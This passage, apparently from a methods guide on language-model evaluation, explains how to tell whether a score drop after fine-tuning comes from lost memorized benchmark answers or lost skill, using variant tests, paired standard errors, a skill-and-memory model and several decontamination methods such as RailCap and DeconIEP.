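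Using dated tests avoids most of this work. LiveBench adds problems every month from contests, news and research papers, though Yao and colleagues note that this takes constant human effort. LiveCodeBench records when each programming problem came out, so a user can select problems published after a model's training data ends. Annual contests can be used the same way. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) reports separate AIME scores for 2024, 2025 and 2026, each averaged over 32 answers per question. For a pair of models whose training data ends in 2025, the 2024 contest could serve as the original and the 2026 contest as the variant. But each contest has very few questions, and some years are harder than others.

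### Base and tuned versions of the same model

Some of these studies scored a base model and its tuned version on both tests, so their results allow the comparison, although none was designed to explain a drop after fine-tuning. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Base model | Tuned model | Original and variant | Change on original | Change on variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | Gemma-7B-it | GSM8K, GSM1k | −19.4 | −17.4 |
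| Gemma-2B | Gemma-2B-it | GSM8K, GSM1k | −7.4 | −5.8 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | GSM8K, GSM1k | −3.8 | −3.5 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 100 GSM8K questions, GSM-Symbolic | −6.0 | −10.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GSM8K, GSM1k | +25.0 | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | DAPO-Qwen-32B | AMC 2023, changed numbers | +58.9 | +58.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | SRPO-Qwen-32B | AMC 2023, changed numbers | +53.3 | +46.5 |

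If lost memorization caused the drops, scores would fall clearly on the original questions and little or not at all on the variants. No pair shows this pattern. Gemma-7B comes closest to a useful test because it lost 19.4 points on GSM8K, but it also lost 17.4 on questions it could not have seen. The difference between the two drops is 2 points, with a standard error of about 2.7 if the four scores are independent, so it may well be zero, and forgotten answers explain little, if any, of the GSM8K drop.

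That doesn't mean Gemma became worse at arithmetic, because a change in how a model answers also lowers its score on both tests. Zhang and colleagues marked an answer wrong if it didn't follow the format of the examples in the prompt. With a second prompt, Gemma-7B's fall grew to 31.4 points on GSM8K and 30.1 on GSM1k. A drop that changes this much with the prompt is at least partly due to format. The variant test can separate lost answers from other causes, but the scoring checks are needed to distinguish lost skill from a change of format.

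### Choosing or building a variant

This check works best with two kinds of variant that have different weaknesses, such as original questions with changed numbers and newly written questions. If the two score drops are similar, neither a memorized method nor a mismatch between old and new questions is likely to explain the result. Where templates exist, as they do for GSM-Symbolic, filling them with new numbers takes almost no effort.

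**Difficulty.** The people or models used to compare difficulty must not have seen either set. They must also get some questions right and some wrong, or their scores can't show a difference. Models older than the benchmark are safe from contamination but usually too weak, as GPT-2 XL was. A recent model with public training data is better, provided a search of that data finds no trace of either set. People can be used instead, but for competition maths they need the right training and must not remember the contest. The sets should also match in detail, with similar numbers of steps, topics and sizes of answer. Otherwise, fine-tuning can affect scores on the two sets differently even if their average difficulty is the same.

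**Format and scoring.** Both sets need the same prompt, example questions, answer type and scoring program. Even then, testing with only one prompt could lead to the wrong conclusion. With the standard prompt, DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL scored 18.7% on GSM8K and 21.7% on GSM1k, so it seemed weak but free of memorization. With a second prompt, it scored 76.0% on GSM8K and 69.6% on GSM1k, a drop of 6.4 points. Llama-3-8B's gap shrank from 5.4 points to 1.3 when the prompt changed.

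**Size.** The tester should fix the number of questions before scoring anything, because adding questions until a difference appears will eventually produce one by chance. When two models answer the same n questions, the standard error of the fall is

√[(l + g − (l − g)²) / n],

where l is the share of questions lost and g the share gained. In the example from the first check, the tuned model lost 13% of 1,000 questions and gained 5%, so the standard error is 1.3 points. If a variant of 1,000 questions has about as many flips, the 95% margin on the excess drop is about 3.7 points. With 200 variant questions it is 6.3 points. The smaller variant could distinguish an excess drop of eight points from zero, but not one of four or five.

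Many versions of one question provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions, because a model that misunderstands the template will probably fail most of its 50 versions. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 rerun of that study on newer models, therefore calculated its margins of error by resampling whole templates rather than single questions. For a fixed number of questions, 500 templates with two versions each are better than 20 templates with 50 versions each.

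**Privacy.** A tester who runs open models on their own machines doesn't have to show the questions to anyone, but testing a closed model means sending them to the company that runs it. Zhang and colleagues accepted that risk and kept back a few finished questions in case of a leak. They published 50 GSM1k questions as examples and promised to release the full set by June 2025, so newer models may have trained on them. MMLU-CF, a multiple-choice test modelled on MMLU, has private test questions and a separate public set for practice.

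### How a variant can mislead

Changed questions are often harder by accident. Contest writers choose numbers that make the working come out neatly, and replacement numbers may not. All 13 models that Yao and colleagues tested scored lower on changed versions of the 2025 AIME problems than on the originals. Two of them were Qwen2.5 base models released before the contest, so they couldn't have memorized it, but their scores fell by less than two points, which could be chance. GSM-Symbolic has slightly more three-digit answers than GSM8K. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested two models and found their addition nearly perfect up to four digits, so larger numbers probably explain little of the fall in scores on GSM-Symbolic. They might matter more for a weaker model. If fine-tuning hurts its arithmetic with large numbers, its score on the variants will fall further than its score on the originals,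 which could hide the loss of memorized answers. The remedy is to draw numbers of the same size as the originals and have solvers who know neither set try both.

Some altered questions are unclear. Mirzadeh and colleagues also added an irrelevant detail to each question, for example that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average, and GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.1%. They didn't release these questions, so the 2026 rerun used a model to write 945 new ones of the same kind. A second model classified only 117 of the added details as irrelevant. Scores fell about as far as in the original study on the full set, but by no more than two points on those 117, which could be chance. The models had mostly given answers that fit a reasonable reading of the question. Fine-tuning can change how a model handles such ambiguity without changing its arithmetic, so unclear questions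 can create a false drop or hide a real one. Having a second person solve each question catches many of the unclear ones. Zhang and colleagues threw out about a third of their draft questions at that stage.

A model can still use a memorized answer when the question is reworded, although the small models that had memorized MATH could not. In the MuSR experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, training on reworded copies helped as much as training on exact ones, and a model that memorized the original questions can presumably use those answers on reworded ones too. If scores on the original and reworded questions fall equally after fine-tuning, the model could therefore still have lost memorized answers. When the base model does equally well on the original and reworded questions but clearly worse when the numbers change, the tester should set the reworded test aside and rely on the changed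 numbers.

GSM-Plus and GSM-Symbolic have been public since 2024, so a recent base model may have memorized these variants along with GSM8K. Fine-tuning could then disrupt its recall of both sets of answers, and equal drops in score would look like lost skill. Running the completion and continuation tests on the variant may reveal this. If the variant was generated from templates, it is simpler to compare the base model's scores on the published questions and on newly generated ones. A model that does better on the published questions has probably seen them.

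A leak of the original questions can also raise the score on a variant that never leaked. This happened with GSM-Plus after GRPO in Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment. Testing on the variant would then miss part of the leak's effect. Newly written questions are less prone to this problem.

New questions may test a slightly different skill. Question writers favour certain settings and methods, and if the new set has more percentage problems and fewer speed problems, scores on it could fall more or less than scores on the original for reasons unrelated to memory. If people can easily pick out the new questions, the sets don't match. The tester can break down both drops by topic and number of steps to see whether one kind of question is responsible, then compare only the kinds that both sets contain.

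Even with a well-matched variant, a drop confined to the original test may have a cause other than the loss of memorized answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may collect training data that resembles a benchmark, or release whichever saved version of a model scores best on it. Either could raise the base model's score even if it had never seen the test questions, and fine-tuning could undo that advantage. The questions flagged in the second check can help distinguish these causes. If the model lost memorized answers, its score should fall more on flagged questions than on unflagged ones of similar difficulty, whereas losing a general advantage on the benchmark should lower its score on both groups.

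## Dividing the drop between lost answers and lost skill

Scoring both models on the original test and a variant gives four numbers. Suppose each test has 1,000 questions, the scoring checks turned up no faults, and the results are as follows:

| Test | Base model | Tuned model | Fall | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 70% | 8 points | 120 | 40 |
| Variant | 66% | 65% | 1 point | 70 | 60 |

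The excess drop is 8 − 1 = 7 points. For these scores, the tuned model lost about seven points' worth of memorized answers and one point's worth of skill, but for some other scores the same subtraction gives the wrong split.

### What the subtraction assumes

Economists call this kind of calculation difference-in-differences. To study the effect of a higher minimum wage, they might compare the change in employment in states that raised it with the change in states that didn't. They use the second change to estimate how employment in the first group would have changed without the increase. Here, the fall on the variant is an estimate of how far the original score would have fallen if the base model had memorized none of the test.

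Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used the same design to measure memorization during pre-training. They measured how much more probable a batch of text became after the model trained on it, then subtracted the change for text the model did not train on. This assumes parallel trends, meaning that without training on the batch, the probabilities of the two sets of text would have changed by the same amount on average. One set can still be harder than the other. The assumption was safe in their study because text was assigned to batches at random. Questions are not randomly assigned to a benchmark or its variant, so the assumption needs checking here.

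Kocyigit and Yildirim had a better comparison, because they trained a clean twin of every contaminated model. Their contamination-gap difference is

(contaminated − clean, on GSM8K) − (contaminated − clean, on GSM-Plus).

The contamination-gap difference estimates how much inflation a model has at one stage of training, while the excess drop estimates how much it lost between two stages. During fine-tuning, the contamination-gap difference falls by the contaminated model's excess drop minus the clean twin's. The excess drop alone is therefore a fair measure of lost inflation only if the same fine-tuning would have given a clean model an excess drop of zero.

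Public models don't come with an otherwise identical version that never saw the test, so the nearest substitute is a model of similar size and ability that shows no sign of having seen it. If the same fine-tuning gives that model an excess drop of three points, then three of the seven points probably aren't due to memorization.

Even with a twin, the figure can be hard to interpret. Kocyigit and Yildirim's contamination-gap difference turned negative for larger models after GRPO, which makes no sense as a measure of inflation. Either the models had learned something from the leak that carried over to GSM-Plus, or the result is noise.

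### The margin of error

The standard error of each fall comes from the flips. Give every question a value of 1 if the tuned model lost it, −1 if the tuned model gained it, and 0 if nothing changed. The average value is the fall in the score, l − g. Squaring turns every flip into a 1, so the average square is l + g. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, which gives the formula from the third check:

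standard error = √[(l + g − (l − g)²) / n].

It is a special case of the paired standard error that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for any comparison of two models on the same questions. In the example:

- original: √[(0.12 + 0.04 − 0.08²) / 1,000] = 1.24 points
- variant: √[(0.07 + 0.06 − 0.01²) / 1,000] = 1.14 points
- excess drop: √(1.24² + 1.14²) = 1.68 points.

The 95% interval for the excess drop is 7 points plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.7 to 10.3 points. If the variant had only 200 questions and the same rate of flips (14 lost and 12 gained), the interval would widen to about 1.4 to 12.6 points.

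Ignoring the flips widens the interval about as much as dropping 800 variant questions. If we use only the four scores and treat them as independent, the interval is 1.3 to 12.7 even with 1,000 questions in each test. Papers often report only the scores. For such cases, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, offers a rule of thumb based on more than 100,000 pairs of models that the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the standard error of one model's score, √[p(1 − p)/n]. Applied to the base model's scores, the rule gives an interval of 3.1 to 10.9, close to the one based on flips.

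If every variant question comes from a particular original question, the two falls are no longer independent, and the variance of the excess drop becomes

(variance of original fall) + (variance of variant fall) − 2 × (their covariance).

The covariance is positive when the model tends to lose a question and its variant together. If 40 of the pairs went from right to wrong in both forms, 20 went from wrong to right in both, and none moved in opposite directions, the standard error falls to 1.28 points and the interval narrows to between 4.5 and 9.5 points. In practice, one can avoid calculating the covariance separately by subtracting the variant's value from the original's for each pair and finding the standard error of the average difference.

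Variants of one question need to be kept as a group, like the templates in the third check. Miller calculated the standard error with and without this grouping for MGSM, which has the same maths problems in several languages, and found that grouping nearly doubled it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small.

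### How many questions are enough

An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a real excess drop, at the usual 5% significance level, if the drop is at least 2.8 standard errors. In the example, that is 4.7 points with 1,000 variant questions and 7.9 with 200. Detecting an excess drop of three points would take about 2,500 questions in each test, and GSM8K has only 1,319. At these flip rates, even an unlimited supply of variant questions would not quite be enough to detect a three-point drop, because the original test alone contributes too much noise.

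Miller gives a smaller figure, about 1,000 questions to detect a three-point difference, but the example is a single comparison of two models whose answers have no randomness. An excess drop would take more questions to detect, because it is the difference between two such comparisons and models' answers vary in practice.

Averaging several sampled answers to each question makes much smaller differences between models detectable. Wang found that randomness in the answers usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, two models that score around 50% must differ by 11 points to pass the usual significance test with unpaired, single answers. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaged answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute. Miller gives a true/false example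 in which greedy decoding makes the answers perfectly repeatable but triples the variation between questions, which resampling cannot reduce.

As before, none of these margins allows for differences between fine-tuning runs.

### A simple model of skill and memory

Even a perfectly precise excess drop can mislead. Let s be the share of questions the model can work out and m the share whose answers it has memorized. Assume that the two are independent, so that memorized answers are as common among the questions it can solve as among those it can't. The model gets everything it can solve, plus the memorized answers among the rest:

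original score = s + m(1 − s).

On the variant it has only its skill, so the variant score is s. Rearranging gives

m = (original − variant) / (1 − variant).

For the base model, m is (78 − 66)/(100 − 66), or about 35%. For the tuned model, it is (70 − 65)/(100 − 65), or about 14%. The fall in m is 21 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about nine points. Fine-tuning apparently removed more than half of the memorized answers.

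If fine-tuning instead raises the model's skill from 66% to 80% and leaves m at 35%, the original score rises by 9.1 points, to 87.1%, while the variant score rises by 14. The excess drop is 4.9 points, even though the model has forgotten nothing. Its memorized answers add less to the original score because it can now solve more of those questions without them.

Lost skill has the opposite effect. Suppose both scores fall by eight points, the original from 78% to 70% and the variant from 66% to 58%. The excess drop is zero, but by the formula m has still fallen from 35% to 29%, so the model has lost memorized answers as well as skill. If it had kept all its memorized answers, they would have made up for some of the lost skill, and the original score would have fallen by only 5.2 points.

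Psychologists face the same problem with human memory. *Discourse on measurement* shows how two influences with additive effects on memory strength can seem to interact when researchers measure the probability of recall. The econometric review *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) states the general condition that anything else separating the two groups must add a constant amount to the average outcome. Memorization violates this condition because it adds m(1 − s), which changes whenever skill changes.

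Changing the scale doesn't easily solve the problem. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, prove that parallel trends can hold on every scale only under restrictive conditions, such as random assignment. They add that recoding a right-or-wrong outcome doesn't affect whether parallel trends hold, but the difficulty here is how skill and memory combine, and recoding the answers doesn't change that.

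Under the model, we can divide the fall on the original test exactly:

- part from lost answers = (fall in m) × (average of 1 − s for the two models)
- part from lost skill = (fall in s) × (1 − average m for the two models).

Using averages is a convention. Using the base model's values for one part and the tuned model's for the other would also add up, with slightly different results. The three cases come out as follows, in percentage points:

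| Case | Fall on original | Fall on variant | Excess drop | From lost answers | From lost skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The main example | 8.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Skill improves, nothing forgotten | −9.1 | −14.0 | 4.9 | 0.0 | −9.1 |
| Both scores fall by eight points | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 5.4 |

When the variant score barely changes, the excess drop is close to the part of the drop that comes from lost answers. The subtraction becomes less reliable as the variant score changes more.

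### How far to trust the model

The weakest assumption is independence, meaning that the base model was as likely to have memorized questions it could solve as questions it couldn't. Its score is inflated by 12 points, the gap between 78% and 66%. If it had memorized only answers to questions it couldn't solve, 12% of the test would be enough to produce that gap. If it had also memorized every question it could solve, the memorized share would be 78%. The scores are consistent with any share between 12% and 78%, so the estimate of 35% depends entirely on assuming independence. The inflation is 12 points before fine-tuning and 5 points after, regardless of which questions the model had memorized.

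In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) used contaminated and clean Hubble models to simulate tests in which the contaminated questions were mostly easy, medium or hard. When they were mostly easy, the raw score often needed no correction, because the clean model would have got those questions right anyway. When they were mostly hard, memorization turned wrong answers into right ones. The researchers chose the difficulty, so the simulation doesn't show which case is typical of public models.

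A tester with a list of flagged questions can check the assumption that memorization and skill are independent. If it holds, the base model should do about as well on variants of the flagged questions as on variants of the others. If the model does much better on one group, it is safer to sort the questions into bands of difficulty and apply the formula within each band.

The formula also assumes that the variant is exactly as hard as the original. An excess drop can survive a mismatch, but m can't. If the variant is four points harder for both models, their true skill on the original questions is 70% and 69%. The excess drop is still seven points, but m now falls from 27% to 3% instead of from 35% to 14%. (Lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests do the reverse, cancelling out of m but shrinking the excess drop by a quarter when there are four options.)

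A mismatch is rarely the same four points for every model. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) therefore fits a curve through the reference models' scores to convert any score on the variant into an expected score on the original. To study a drop, a tester can measure how far the base and tuned models each score above the curve, then subtract the tuned model's inflation from the base model's. Dekoninck and colleagues tested the method on models they had fine-tuned on half of each benchmark, using the other half to measure the true inflation. The estimates correlated strongly with the true values (r² = 0.94). Only three were clearly too high, all for models that had reached the maximum score on the contaminated questions.

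In the same experiments, measured inflation depended on the kind of variant. For models tuned on GSM8K, it was on average 2.28 times as large with newly generated questions as with reworded ones, so a tester who used only reworded questions would have missed more than half of the inflation.

Finally, subtracting one score from the other attributes the whole difference to memorization, even if part of it has other causes. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) examines one such gap, in which Anthropic's Sonnet model scored 84.0% on GPQA-Diamond but only 54.7% on newer, less exposed questions in the same subjects. The higher score left out the runs in which the model never reached an answer. Counting those runs as wrong lowered it to 62.6%, which removed 21.4 points of the 29.3-point gap and left 7.9 that exposure could explain. Part of that remainder may instead reflect difficulty, since the newer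 questions came from a set labelled hard.

### What each pattern supports

| Pattern | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the original falls | The model lost memorized answers and kept its skill | It lost a knack for that benchmark's style of question, or its variant score was too near 0% or 100% to move |
| Both fall alike | The model lost skill | It changed how it answers; it had memorized the variant too; or lost skill is masking some lost answers |
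| Both fall, the original more | The model lost memorized answers and some skill | Fine-tuning harmed a kind of question that is more common in the original |
| Only the variant falls | The model lost skill, and memorized answers are propping up the original score | The variant has some added difficulty, such as larger numbers, that fine-tuning made worse |

The last pattern deserves more suspicion than it gets, because people rarely run a variant when the score on a public test holds steady. Suppose the original stays at 78% while the variant falls from 66% to 60%. If m had not changed, the original score would have fallen by about four points, so m must have risen from 35% to 45%. Fine-tuning may have led the model to use memorized answers it had not been using, as it did in Kocyigit and Yildirim's models, or the tuning data may have contained test questions.

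A nonsignificant excess drop also isn't enough to show that "both fall alike", because the true excess could still be large if the margin of error is wide. It is sounder to decide in advance how small a difference counts as no difference, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does for its own comparisons. If the limit is two points, the whole interval has to lie between −2 and 2. No result could meet that standard with the main example's margin of 3.3 points.

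Two models can pass an equivalence test just because their scores are near the top or bottom of the scale. In the simulations in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor*, the difference between two groups shrank towards zero as more of the data piled up at either end. The confidence interval also narrowed, so equivalence tests wrongly found the groups equivalent. If two models both score 99% on a variant, the narrow confidence interval around their difference shows only that the variant is too easy.

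### Comparing flagged and unflagged questions

Comparing the falls on flagged and unflagged questions gives a separate estimate that doesn't need the variant score. Suppose the list from the second check has 200 of the 1,000 original questions, and the tester divides the test into an easier and a harder half:

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Easier half | 150 questions: 10 lost, 1 gained (fall of 6.0 points) | 350 questions: 12 lost, 8 gained (fall of 1.1 points) |
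| Harder half | 50 questions: 26 lost, 1 gained (fall of 50.0 points) | 450 questions: 72 lost, 30 gained (fall of 9.3 points) |

Accuracy fell by 17.0 points on flagged questions and 5.8 on unflagged ones. But three-quarters of the flagged questions are easy, and accuracy fell less on easy questions in both groups. With the same mix of easy and hard questions, the unflagged group would have fallen by 3.2 points. The difference between the groups is therefore 13.8 points after matching for difficulty, with a margin of about six, compared with 11.2 before. Since flagged questions make up a fifth of the test, forgotten answers to them account for about 2.8 points of the eight-point drop.

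An uneven mix of difficulty can reverse a difference as well as shrink it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) gives an example from Canada in the 1970s. French-speaking families had more children on average than English-speaking families both inside and outside Quebec, but fewer in the country as a whole, because most French-speaking families lived in Quebec, where both groups had smaller families. In the same way, accuracy could fall more on flagged questions than on unflagged ones at every level of difficulty, yet fall less on flagged questions overall.

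Difficulty must be measured in a way that doesn't depend on memory, such as by the base model's success rate on a changed-number version of each question or by a clean model's success rate. The base model's score on the original questions is unsuitable because it makes memorized questions look easy.

The 2.8 points are well below the 7.2 estimated for lost answers with the model of skill and memory. The two figures are compatible if the list of flagged questions is incomplete, and it almost certainly is. Wei and colleagues tested several simple detectors on questions planted in the Hubble models. The AUC was between 0.97 and 1 for questions with 64 or more copies in the training data, but only between 0.52 and 0.56, barely better than guessing, for questions with a single copy. A list based on such scores will mostly contain heavily copied questions and leave lightly memorized ones in the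 unflagged group. Losses on those will make the two groups look more alike than they are.

### Regression to the mean

Flips can also mislead because of regression to the mean. An extreme measurement is usually partly due to luck, so the next one tends to be closer to average. Galton noticed this pattern in the nineteenth century, when he found that very tall parents tend to have children shorter than themselves. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that, without an equivalent comparison group, this is easy to mistake for the effect of a treatment.

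Suppose a model solves certain questions half the time. If we retest it on the ones it got right in one run, it will fail about half of them, even though the model hasn't changed. A table of losses that includes only questions the base model got right will therefore exaggerate forgetting. The exaggeration is greater for questions the model answers less reliably. Memorized answers are probably more reliable than most, so this effect can inflate the apparent loss on questions not flagged as memorized and hide a real loss of memorized answers.

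The bias can also run the other way. One sign Wu and colleagues looked for was a right answer after the model had seen only part of the text. A list of questions flagged this way would include some that the model had solved by luck. The model would tend to get those wrong next time with or without fine-tuning, so it is safer to flag questions whose wording the model can complete exactly.

The tester can remove most of the problem by taking two precautions. The first is to count losses and gains over all the questions in each group, as in the table above, not just those the base model got right. The second is to score the base model again after completing the list. The model is unchanged between the two runs, so any fall on the flagged questions is regression to the mean.

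Choosing a benchmark because its score fell furthest can produce the same effect, even if the model has forgotten nothing. Suppose a team scores a tuned model on 20 tests as noisy as the original test in the example, and fine-tuning had no real effect on any of them. The largest of the 20 drops will still average about 2.3 points. If the team then builds a variant of that one test, the variant score will probably hold steady, and the team will find an excess drop of about two points that is due only to luck. Rescoring with fresh answers removes the luck in the answers, but not the luck in which questions the test happened to include.

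## Estimating the base model's score without memorized answers

Sometimes there is no good variant test, because new questions would need experts to write them or every altered version may already be public. The alternative is to keep the original questions and estimate what the base model would have scored if it hadn't memorized any of them. The tuned model may still have some answers memorized, so both scores need the same correction.

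Researchers usually validate a correction by training two otherwise identical models, one with test questions leaked into its training data and one without. A good correction lowers the contaminated model's score to match the clean model's and does not change scores on questions that weren't leaked.

### Leaving out or rewording questions

The obvious correction is to leave out the questions that look memorized. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, give a formula for what the model then scores:

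score = [(1 − c)(1 − f) × U + c × m × L] / [(1 − c)(1 − f) + c × m],

where c is the share of the test that leaked, f the detector's false-alarm rate, m the share of leaked questions it misses, and U and L the model's scores on unleaked and leaked questions. Suppose half the test leaked, and the model scores 90% on that half and 50% on the rest, or 70% overall. LiRA, the strong detector described earlier, missed 54% of seen texts at a 5% false-alarm rate. Filtering with it would lower the score only to 64.5%, still far above 50%. Filtering can also change how hard the test is, because the remaining questions may not be typical.

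Rewording the questions keeps the whole test but misses most of the inflation. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) fine-tuned four models on the public wording of 100 GSM8K questions, with four seeds each. Compared with unleaked questions, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. Comparing the two wordings would therefore reveal only six of the 25 points of inflation and miss about 76%. The 95% interval for the missed share is 50% to 113%, so the six points can't be reliably scaled up to estimate the full inflation.

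Rewording can also make a question harder. Opoku and Banahene allow for this with a private set of questions and rewrites that no model can have memorized. If the gap between wordings is 2 to 10 points on the public test and 0 to 3 points on the private set, and the ordinary effect of rewriting differs by at most one point between the sets, the inflation tied to exact wording lies between 2 − 3 − 1 = −2 and 10 − 0 + 1 = 11 points. That range is too wide to help much in interpreting an eight-point drop.

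### Sampling at a higher temperature

A probe that takes less compute is to score the model at temperature 0 and again at temperature 1. The fortyfold fall that Schaeffer and colleagues saw in heavily contaminated MATH models began only above a temperature of about 0.56. At temperature 1, models that had seen 1,000 copies of the test scored at the level of models that had seen none.

The earlier example of a 200-token solution shows why accuracy falls so late as the temperature rises. At temperature 1, a model that gives each correct token a 99% probability recites the whole solution only 13% of the time. If the other 1% belongs to a single alternative token, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the odds of each correct token from 99:1 to 9,801:1, and the model succeeds about 98% of the time. Longer solutions are more sensitive to temperature because the model has to get more tokens right.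 In the largest model, with 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

The probe needs only written answers and a temperature setting, so it works on many closed models. But Schaeffer and colleagues' models had almost no mathematical skill, so random sampling could lower their scores almost only by disrupting recitation. In a large model, one badly chosen token can also derail a solution that the model is working out rather than reciting, and this is more likely in long solutions. The score at temperature 1 is therefore not an estimate of skill. Fine-tuning may also make a model more certain of each token, in which case the tuned model's score would fall less than the base model's even if both had memorized the same answers. If a model's score falls more than it does on an unexposed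 test with solutions of similar length, that is a reason to suspect recall, but it is not proof.

TED (Dong et al., 2024) samples many answers, discards those that closely resemble the greedy answer, and scores the rest. Chai and colleagues tried it on models fine-tuned on three copies of some MMLU questions. It lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on those questions from 92.1% to 86.4%, still far above the clean twin's 57.6%. It lowered Mistral-7B's score from 89.2% to 22.4%, about half the clean twin's 45.1%. *LNE-Blocking* (2025) explains that TED can correct too little because nearly every sample from a heavily contaminated model is the memorized answer, which leaves too few others to score. Its own method uses the model's uncertainty to estimate contamination, then blocks the memorized output more strongly the more contaminated the model appears.

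### Blocking recall as the model answers

*Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called RailCap. The tester first records the model's greedy answer, then samples new ones. Whenever the last few tokens of a sample match a stretch of the greedy answer, RailCap lowers the probability of the next greedy token to that of the second most likely token. The method is based on two observations. Samples on leaked questions kept returning to the greedy answer, while samples on unleaked questions spread out. Where the contaminated and clean models chose different tokens, the clean model's choice was the contaminated model's second most likely token about half the time.

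RailCap needs control over token probabilities but no clean model. Hou and colleagues report that, of the methods they compared, it came closest to the clean models' behaviour. It may still be risky for strong models, because a model that is sure 12 × 8 is 96 will also write much the same thing every time, and once RailCap activates, the chance of writing 96 is at most one half.

With access to the weights, a tester can try to switch off the parts of the model that recall answers. Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, looked for "shortcut neurons", internal units that contribute to contaminated scores but not to ordinary skill:

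1. Fine-tune one copy of a model on data with test questions and another on data without them.
2. Run both on the test and find the neurons whose activity differs most.
3. Replace the activity of these neurons, in groups of 512, with that of the original model. Keep the groups that lower the contaminated model's score and leave the clean one's alone.
4. Make the same replacement, token by token, in any model under test.

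About 5,000 neurons were enough, or 1.4% of those in Llama-2-7B. These are the scores on the half of GSM8K that the researchers leaked:

| Further training | Llama-2-7B | After patching | Mistral-7B | After patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 18.5% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Leaked questions, one copy | 40.5% | 27.0% | 58.5% | 42.0% |
| Leaked questions, five copies | 80.0% | 30.2% | 88.7% | 45.6% |
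| General instructions | 20.2% | 21.5% | 42.5% | 43.0% |
| GSM8K training questions | 35.0% | 28.5% | 49.6% | 45.3% |

The patch removed most of the inflation, but it also lowered the scores of models that had trained only on legitimate GSM8K questions. Zhu and colleagues say this removed an unfair advantage in format. It may also have removed some skill, since the same training had raised Mistral's score on a separate set of maths problems by 11 points. Zhu and colleagues found that the patch changed MMLU scores little, but when Chai and colleagues tried it on three newer models, scores on an unrelated test changed by 6 to 26 points. Chai and colleagues were, however, comparing the patch with their own competing method.

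The first row of the table matters most for a suspect base model. The scores in that row don't change because patching a model with its own activity does nothing. The method assumes that the original model is clean, so it cannot correct that model's score. The method could help if the leak happened during an earlier round of tuning and the version before that round is still available. For a leak in pre-training, the tester would need a version saved before the leak.

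DeconIEP, Chai and colleagues' method, has a similar requirement. It slightly changes the numbers that represent each token at the model's input, without changing the question's wording. A small network, trained on 400 other questions from the benchmark, generates changes that make the model's output resemble that of a less contaminated reference model. On the leaked MMLU questions, the method lowered Mistral's score from 89.2% to 45.8%, almost exactly the clean twin's score. Llama-3's score fell only to 74.1%, 16.5 points above its clean twin's. Allowing changes three times as large cut that error to 3.4 points, but increased the drop on an unrelated test from 4.1 to 7.0 points. Without a clean twin, a tester can't know which setting to use.

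Results were broadly stable even when the reference model had trained on up to 30% of the test questions. The bigger worry for a before-and-after comparison is that DeconIEP pulls every model towards the reference. If the base model has far more real skill than the reference and fine-tuning destroys half of that advantage, correcting both scores could hide much of the loss. Chai and colleagues' experiments don't test this case, because their clean twins had only general instruction tuning on top of the reference.

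### Using disagreement between copies of the model

Sun, Zhan and Gales (2026), in *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination*, avoid the need for a clean model. They repeat the contaminated training five times with different seeds, which change the order of the examples. Memorization depends partly on that order, so the five versions should disagree more about memorized answers than about questions they can really solve. For each multiple-choice question, the correction is

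corrected probability of the right answer = (1 − 2σ) × original probability,

where σ is the standard deviation of that probability across the five versions. The other options share the rest in their original proportions. Suppose the model gives the right answer 90% and one wrong answer 8%. If σ is 0.3, the right answer falls to 36%, the wrong one rises to 51%, and the model loses the mark. If the versions agree, almost nothing changes. This is debiasing. In the unlearning version, the researchers train the model to produce the corrected probabilities itself.

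They leaked half of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and scored both halves. The first two columns below are their results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The last two show what the score on a whole test would be if half or a tenth of it had leaked, assuming the effect on leaked and unleaked questions stays the same.

| Correction | Leaked questions | Unleaked questions | Half leaked | A tenth leaked |
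|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6% | 42.2% | 51.4% | 44.0% |
| Rewording and reordering options | 51.8% | 41.5% | 46.7% | 42.5% |
| DeconIEP | 42.7% | 32.0% | 37.4% | 33.1% |
| Debiasing, all questions | 43.7% | 30.0% | 36.9% | 31.4% |
| Unlearning, confident answers only | 52.0% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 35.0% |
| Correct result | 43.4% | 42.2% | 42.8% | 42.3% |

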